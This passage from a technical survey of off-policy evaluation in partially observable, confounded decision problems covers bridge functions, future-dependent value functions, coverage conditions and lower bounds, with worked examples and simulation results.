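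The target policy is the one an analyst would consider optimal after fitting a standard model to these records. Its true value is −2.275, worse than the logging policy's −1.799. The table shows the results of 50 repetitions with 10,000 sequences each. The last column is the share of repetitions in which the method correctly ranked the target policy below the logging policy.

| Method | Mean estimate | RMSE | Correct ranking |
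|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal, automatic tuning | −2.459 | 0.258 | 100% |
| Proximal, best single setting | −2.370 | 0.599 | 82% |
| Standard model that ignores confounding | −1.261 | 1.015 | 0% |
| Average logged reward | −1.799 | 0.477 | n/a |

An analyst who ignored confounding would choose a harmful policy and then, on fresh data, conclude every time that it was an improvement. The standard model's estimates had a standard deviation of only 0.054, so their spread would not raise suspicion.

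The large errors under the best single setting came partly from a minority of unstable runs. Rare actions are one likely reason. Each action other than the best one had a probability of 0.0125 in the logged data, so its weight would be 80 even without confounding, and two such actions in a row would give a weight of 6,400.

Bennett and Kallus used automatic tuning to deal with the unstable runs. The method has several settings, such as the strength of the penalties, and an analyst cannot choose among them by comparing the estimates with the true value. Bennett and Kallus computed the estimate under 81 combinations of settings, discarded any estimate outside the range of observed rewards, and took the median of the rest. They had noticed in earlier runs that estimates tended to be either fairly accurate or far outside that range. Unlike picking the best single setting, this procedure uses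 no information about the true value. They warn that it may complicate statistical inference, and Theorem 3 does not cover such a median.

This experiment is also not a clean test of the identification theory, because the rank condition fails. The simulator has 2,880 states but only 1,440 possible observations, since diabetes status is hidden and diabetic and non-diabetic patients with the same vital signs look the same. Bridge functions might still exist for the particular outcomes involved, but the paper's general argument does not guarantee that they do.

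Bennett and Kallus report that their method has high variance even in the three-state problem with about 1,000 sequences, and note that errors may build up because it fits the bridges one after another. They suggest fitting all the bridges at once, and consider developing more practical algorithms the most important next step.

### Later bridge methods for POMDPs

One weakness of the theory is that it assumes bridge errors shrink quickly without showing that this is achievable. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Episodic Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes under Non-Parametric Models* (2022), Miao, Qi and Zhang argue that flexible estimators may not reach the required speed when very different bridge functions fit the data almost equally well. Their method uses only outcome bridges, fitted backwards from the last step, so it needs no product of weights.

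They proved the first finite-sample error bound for confounded POMDPs with continuous states and flexible models. The bound grows with T^(7/2), where T is the number of decisions, so doubling T multiplies it by about 11, apart from factors that depend on how hard each bridge equation is to solve. This is much slower than exponential growth, but it relies on an added assumption that errors passed from step to step do not compound without limit. In their simulations, the error grew polynomially with T and shrank more slowly than 1/√n as the sample size n increased. Without the action bridge, the method also loses double robustness.

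Other researchers have used bridge functions to learn a model of the system for planning as well as evaluation. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, correct the model's reward part using products of observable matrices. They leave the transition part as an average over the hidden factor under the logging policy, so confounding can still distort it. In a simulated intensive care unit, their learned policy scored about 1.4% higher than one from an uncorrected model. The simulation doesn't meet their theory's requirement of as many observations as full states, because it has four observations and eight full states.

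Hong, Qi and Xu (2024) used bridge functions to recover both the rewards and the transitions between observations, in a form that can evaluate policies based on the whole recorded history. Their estimator fits some preliminary quantities on one half of the data and the bridges on the other. In *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2026) replaced this single split with cross-fitting. In a simulation with two decisions and 1,920 records, cross-fitting reduced the mean squared error in predicting the next observation from 0.077 to 0.025. With 240 records, the cross-fitted version did about as well as the single split did with 1,920. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos did not measure the error in a policy's value, and they leave to future work a version that is insensitive to small errors in the preliminary estimates. The 2021 estimator already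 has this protection for its own bridge functions.

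## 2022 to 2026: future-dependent value functions and the limits later found

The 2021 estimator handles hidden confounding, but its weights can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Bennett and Kallus next worked on this exponential growth with six other researchers. *Future-Dependent Value-Based Off-Policy Evaluation in POMDPs* (Uehara, Kiyohara and colleagues, 2022) studies a POMDP in which the logging policy depended only on the recorded observations, so there is no hidden confounding. The analyst also knows the logging policy's probability of taking each action.

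Ordinary importance weighting therefore gives the right answer on average, but with high variance. In a POMDP, the next observation can depend on the whole history, even if both policies look only at the current observation, so standard methods have to treat that history as the state. The ratio of how often the two policies produce a given history is the product of all the action ratios along it, so the curse of horizon returns. The 2020 method avoided such products by comparing how often the policies visit each recorded state, but here the state is hidden.

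### A value function of the future

Let V(S) be the expected discounted sum of rewards when the target policy starts from state S. Nobody can compute V(S) from the records if S is hidden. Uehara and colleagues replace it with a function g of the future F, which consists of the current observation and possibly a few later observations and actions. A future-dependent value function satisfies

E( g(F) | S ) = V(S)

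where the average is over futures that the logging policy produced. Averaging g(F) over the starts of logged trajectories then gives the target policy's value.

Suppose V is 10 in a good state and 4 in a bad one, and F is a single observation that is correct 80% of the time. Then g is 12 after a good observation and 2 after a bad one, since 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10 and 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. If the observation is correct only 60% of the time, g becomes 22 and −8, because weaker information leads to more extreme values, as it does with bridge functions.

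To learn g from data, start with the Bellman equation, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next:

V(S) = E( ω ( R + γ V(S′) ) | S )

Here ω is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the current action only, and S′ is the next state. Given S′, what follows does not depend on how the system got there, so g can replace V on both sides:

0 = E( ω ( R + γ g(F′) ) − g(F) | S )

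where F′ is the future from the next step. This equation still refers to S. Let H be the history, meaning the observations and actions from some number of steps before the current one. Given S, the history carries no further information about what happens next, so averaging over the states that could follow H gives

0 = E( ω ( R + γ b(F′) ) − b(F) | H )

which involves only recorded variables. The letter b stands for any solution, because there may be solutions other than g.

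Conditioning on F instead of H would not work in general, because F is a noisy measurement of S and g(F) contains that noise. Economists have the same problem when a regression includes a badly measured variable. They solve it with an instrumental variable, which is related to the true quantity but not to the measurement noise, and here the history H is the instrument.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that every solution b gives the correct policy value under three conditions:

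- A solution exists, which generally requires the future to be informative about the state.
- The history is informative enough about the state, which is the completeness condition from the single-decision case.
- The logged data cover the states that the target policy reaches and the actions it takes.

In finite models, the first two conditions hold if the rank of the matrix of joint probabilities of F and H equals the number of states that occur in the logged data. The matrix involves only recorded variables, so an analyst who knows the number of states can check its rank.

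There must be at least as many possible futures as states, but a single observation need not distinguish all the states. In the sepsis simulator, two consecutive observations might reveal the hidden diabetes status if the vital signs of diabetic and non-diabetic patients change differently.

The new method and bridge functions cannot replace each other. Bridge functions cannot easily use longer futures, because later observations depend on the logged action and the outcome-side proxy must not depend on it. The new method needs the logging probabilities, which depend on the hidden state when there is confounding.

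### Estimation and the error bound

The estimator solves a minimax problem like those for bridge functions. It picks b from a class Q to minimize the largest value, over test functions ξ in a class Ξ, of the logged average of

[ ω ( R + γ b(F′) ) − b(F) ] ξ(H) − λ ξ(H)²

where λ controls a penalty on large test functions. The policy's value is then the average of b over initial futures.

With linear functions this has a simple solution. Let φ(F) be a list of features of the future, ψ(H) a list of features of the history, and b(F) = φ(F)ᵀθ. Without penalties, the coefficients θ solve

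E( ψ(H) ( φ(F) − γ ω φ(F′) )ᵀ ) θ = E( ω R ψ(H) )

Least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard method for fully recorded states, solves the same equation with features of the state in place of φ and ψ. The new method uses the future to represent the value and the history to test the equation.

Uehara and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error is at most a constant (which depends on λ) times

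1/(1−γ)² × C × I × D × √( log( |Q| |Ξ| / δ ) / n )

The factors have the following meanings:

- 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. It is 20 when γ=0.95.
- C is the largest value that any function in Q or Ξ can take, or 1 if that is larger.
- I measures how large the error in the Bellman equation given the state can be relative to the error given the history. It is large if the history is a weak instrument.
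- D compares the Bellman error in the states that the target policy visits with the error in the logged states. It is small if the logged data cover the target policy's states well.
- The last factor shrinks as the number of records n grows, and is larger for richer function classes.

The bound contains no explicit product of action ratios, so the paper describes the method as breaking the curse of horizon. The bound requires Q to contain a valid b, and Ξ to contain the Bellman error of every function in Q. Uehara and colleagues acknowledge that the method can scale exponentially with the length of F. For example, ten possible observations give 1,000 sequences of length three, before counting actions. But they expect that futures much shorter than the whole trajectory will often be enough.

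### The CartPole experiment

The experiment uses CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Uehara and colleagues added random noise to all four. The logging policy took a random action 30% of the time, and the target policies did so between 10% and 70% of the time.

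Each test used 1,000 trajectories of 100 steps, and the researchers repeated it with 100 random seeds. Their method used a three-step history and a one-step future. They compared it with importance weighting over whole sequences and with a minimax method that treats the noisy observation as the state. The new method had a lower mean squared error than both, including when the logging policy took random actions only 10% of the time. The paper presents these results only in graphs, on a logarithmic scale.

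In further tests with 20 seeds, also reported only in graphs, histories of one, two and three steps gave similar results. Adding future steps slightly increased the bias, which the researchers attribute to the larger number of inputs. One noisy reading of every state variable was already informative enough, so the task doesn't demonstrate the benefit of longer futures. None of the tests varied the trajectory length, so they don't show how the error grows with the horizon.

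### The function itself can be exponentially large

The factor C in the error bound must be at least as large as the function b that the method estimates. Zhang and Jiang (2024), in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions*, examined how large b is. Jiang also co-wrote the 2022 paper. The 2024 paper assumes a fixed number of decisions T, rewards between 0 and 1, and futures that run to the end of the trajectory.

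If the two policies are the same, the sum of the remaining rewards, which is at most T, is a valid future-dependent value function. If they differ, multiplying this sum by the action ratios of all remaining steps gives a valid one. With a ratio of 2 at each of 10 steps, the multiplier is 1,024, as large as the importance weights that the method was meant to avoid. A second construction uses the pseudo-inverse, a standard way to solve equations with many solutions, but its guarantee also worsens exponentially if the futures are random enough.

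In some problems every valid function is large, although these constructions do not prove that. Suppose the state is a hidden bit, the final reward equals the bit, and the target policy always keeps it. At each of 10 steps, the logging policy keeps the bit with probability 1/2 and otherwise replaces it with a new random one. Nothing reveals the bit before the end. The starting bit affects the future only if all 10 actions keep it, which happens with probability 1/1,024. For g to average 1 when the starting bit is 1 and 0 when it is 0, its values at the end of such trajectories must differ by 1,024 between the two starting bits.

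### Outcome coverage and belief coverage

Zhang and Jiang found two conditions that rule out this growth. One of them, outcome coverage, concerns what happens from the current step onward. Suppose we draw logged futures from each state and use each future to calculate the probability of every state, treating all states as equally likely beforehand. The matrix Σ contains the averages of these probabilities for each state the futures were drawn from. Σ is the identity matrix if futures always reveal the state, and it has no inverse if they reveal nothing about it. In the example with an 80% accurate observation, the entries are 0.68 on the diagonal and 0.32 elsewhere.

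A future-dependent value function stays small if the entries of Σ⁻¹V are small, where V lists the values of the states. The preferred version of outcome coverage also weights each future by its total reward. If this version gives a coverage number of K, some valid function is no larger than T × K. When the two policies are the same, K is 1 and the function is the sum of the remaining rewards.

Belief coverage concerns the steps before the current one. A belief is the probability of each hidden state given the history. The condition requires weights on the logged histories that make the average belief match how often the target policy is in each state, and it limits the average squared weight. Suppose half of the logged histories imply an 80% chance of the good state and half imply a 20% chance, while the target policy is in the good state 90% of the time. Weights of 2.33 on the first half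 and −0.33 on the second achieve the match, with an average squared weight of 2.8.

Under both conditions, the error of the 2022 estimator is at most proportional to T² × (K+1) × √(B/n), where B is the limit on the average squared weight. This formula omits factors for the single-step action ratio and the size of the function classes. The bound is polynomial in T if K and B do not grow exponentially. The bound also assumes that the function classes contain no functions much larger than necessary.

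Both papers extend the method from policies that use only the current observation to policies with memory, but the data must then cover combinations of states and memories. If a policy stores its entire history, this again requires the product of all action ratios, a problem Zhang and Jiang call the curse of memory. A policy that stores little can avoid it, even if the stored information is old, such as one bit from the first step.

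### Target policies that use the whole history

In *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*, Zhang and Jiang (2025) ask whether a better method could evaluate target policies that use the whole history. They call a method model-free if it looks up the target policy's choices only for histories that occur in the data, as importance weighting and the 2022 estimator do.

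They prove that no model-free method can guarantee accurate estimates from a polynomial number of records, even if the logging policy has no memory and each observation is informative about the state. To see why, suppose a logging policy chooses between two actions at random for 20 steps, and the target policy follows one fixed sequence. Each record has a 1 in 524,288 chance of matching the target policy's first 19 actions. A set of 10,000 records will therefore probably contain no matching history on which the method could look up the target policy's last action, which may determine the whole reward.

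A model-based method can avoid this by fitting a complete POMDP to the data by maximum likelihood. It then simulates the target policy in the fitted model, where it can look up the policy's choice after any history. The table shows when each type of method has a polynomial guarantee, assuming that the logged data cover the relevant actions and beliefs.

| Logging policy | Target policy | Each observation is informative | Only longer futures are informative |
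|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | No memory | Both types | Both types |
| No memory | Uses history | Model-based only | Model-based only |
| Uses history | Uses history | Model-based only | Not model-free; model-based left open |

Zhang and Jiang conjectured that the open case was intractable. It is practically important, because doctors and teachers remember what they did before.

### When the logging policy has a memory

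In October 2026, Luo, Zhou and colleagues settled the open case in *Revealing After Overwriting*, proving that no method has a polynomial guarantee there. They construct two POMDPs with four actions and at most four states per step. As in the earlier example, the state contains a hidden bit, the final reward equals the bit, and the target policy always keeps it. The models differ only in how the first action sets the bit. Under the target policy, the bit is 1 with probability 1/4 in one model and 3/4 in the other, and these probabilities are the policy's values.

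At each of the T−1 steps before the last, the logging policy keeps the bit with probability 1/4. Otherwise it resets the bit, replacing the old value with a new one drawn the same way in both models. Only trajectories without a reset can therefore help tell the models apart, and they occur with probability 4^-(T−1).

In the earlier example, outcome coverage would fail, which would reveal the problem. Here it holds because the logging policy has a memory. The actions that keep and reset the bit each have two versions. The policy stores the version of its first action until it resets the bit, and after that the version of its latest reset. This memory is correlated with the bit and influences which version of the reset the policy uses. That version affects the next observation, which therefore carries information about the value the reset just erased. As a result, the future helps identify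 the state within each model, but doesn't help determine which model is correct. The measures of action, belief and outcome coverage stay below 9, 113 and 245, respectively, for every T.

With T=10, one trajectory in 4⁹ = 262,144 has no reset, so a dataset of 50,000 contains only 0.19 such trajectories on average. Luo and colleagues prove that with about 50,000 trajectories or fewer, any estimator misses the true value by more than 1/8 with probability at least 3/8 in at least one of the two models. With T=20, the same bound holds for up to about 53 billion trajectories. The bound applies even if the analyst knows both candidate models exactly and only has to decide between them.

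This is a worst case built for the proof, and records from real decision makers with memory may be much easier to use. But it shows that the usual coverage conditions do not guarantee success.

Luo and colleagues also give a condition that is sufficient for target policies without memory. With a logging policy that has memory, a function g(F) can have the right average given the state and still be wrong after particular histories. They require instead that

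E( g(F) | S, H ) = V(S)

for every complete history H and in every candidate model, with a limit on the average of g(F)². If the data also cover the actions and beliefs, the maximum-likelihood model gives an accurate value from a number of trajectories that grows polynomially with T. In a variant of their construction with eight actions, a function that is right on average has a mean square below 2,660 for every T. A function that is right after every history has a mean square that grows like 4^(T−2).

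Where this condition fails, extra measurements can help. Reading the bit with a sensor of known accuracy before a reset erases it preserves the evidence. If the sensor has an unknown bias, readings before a reset are not enough, because a high share of 1s could come from either the bit or the bias. Adding readings after a reset solves this, since the analyst knows how often a reset produces a 1 and can calibrate the sensor by comparing those readings with that rate. With a fixed average number of both kinds of reading per trajectory, the number of trajectories needed no longer depends on T.
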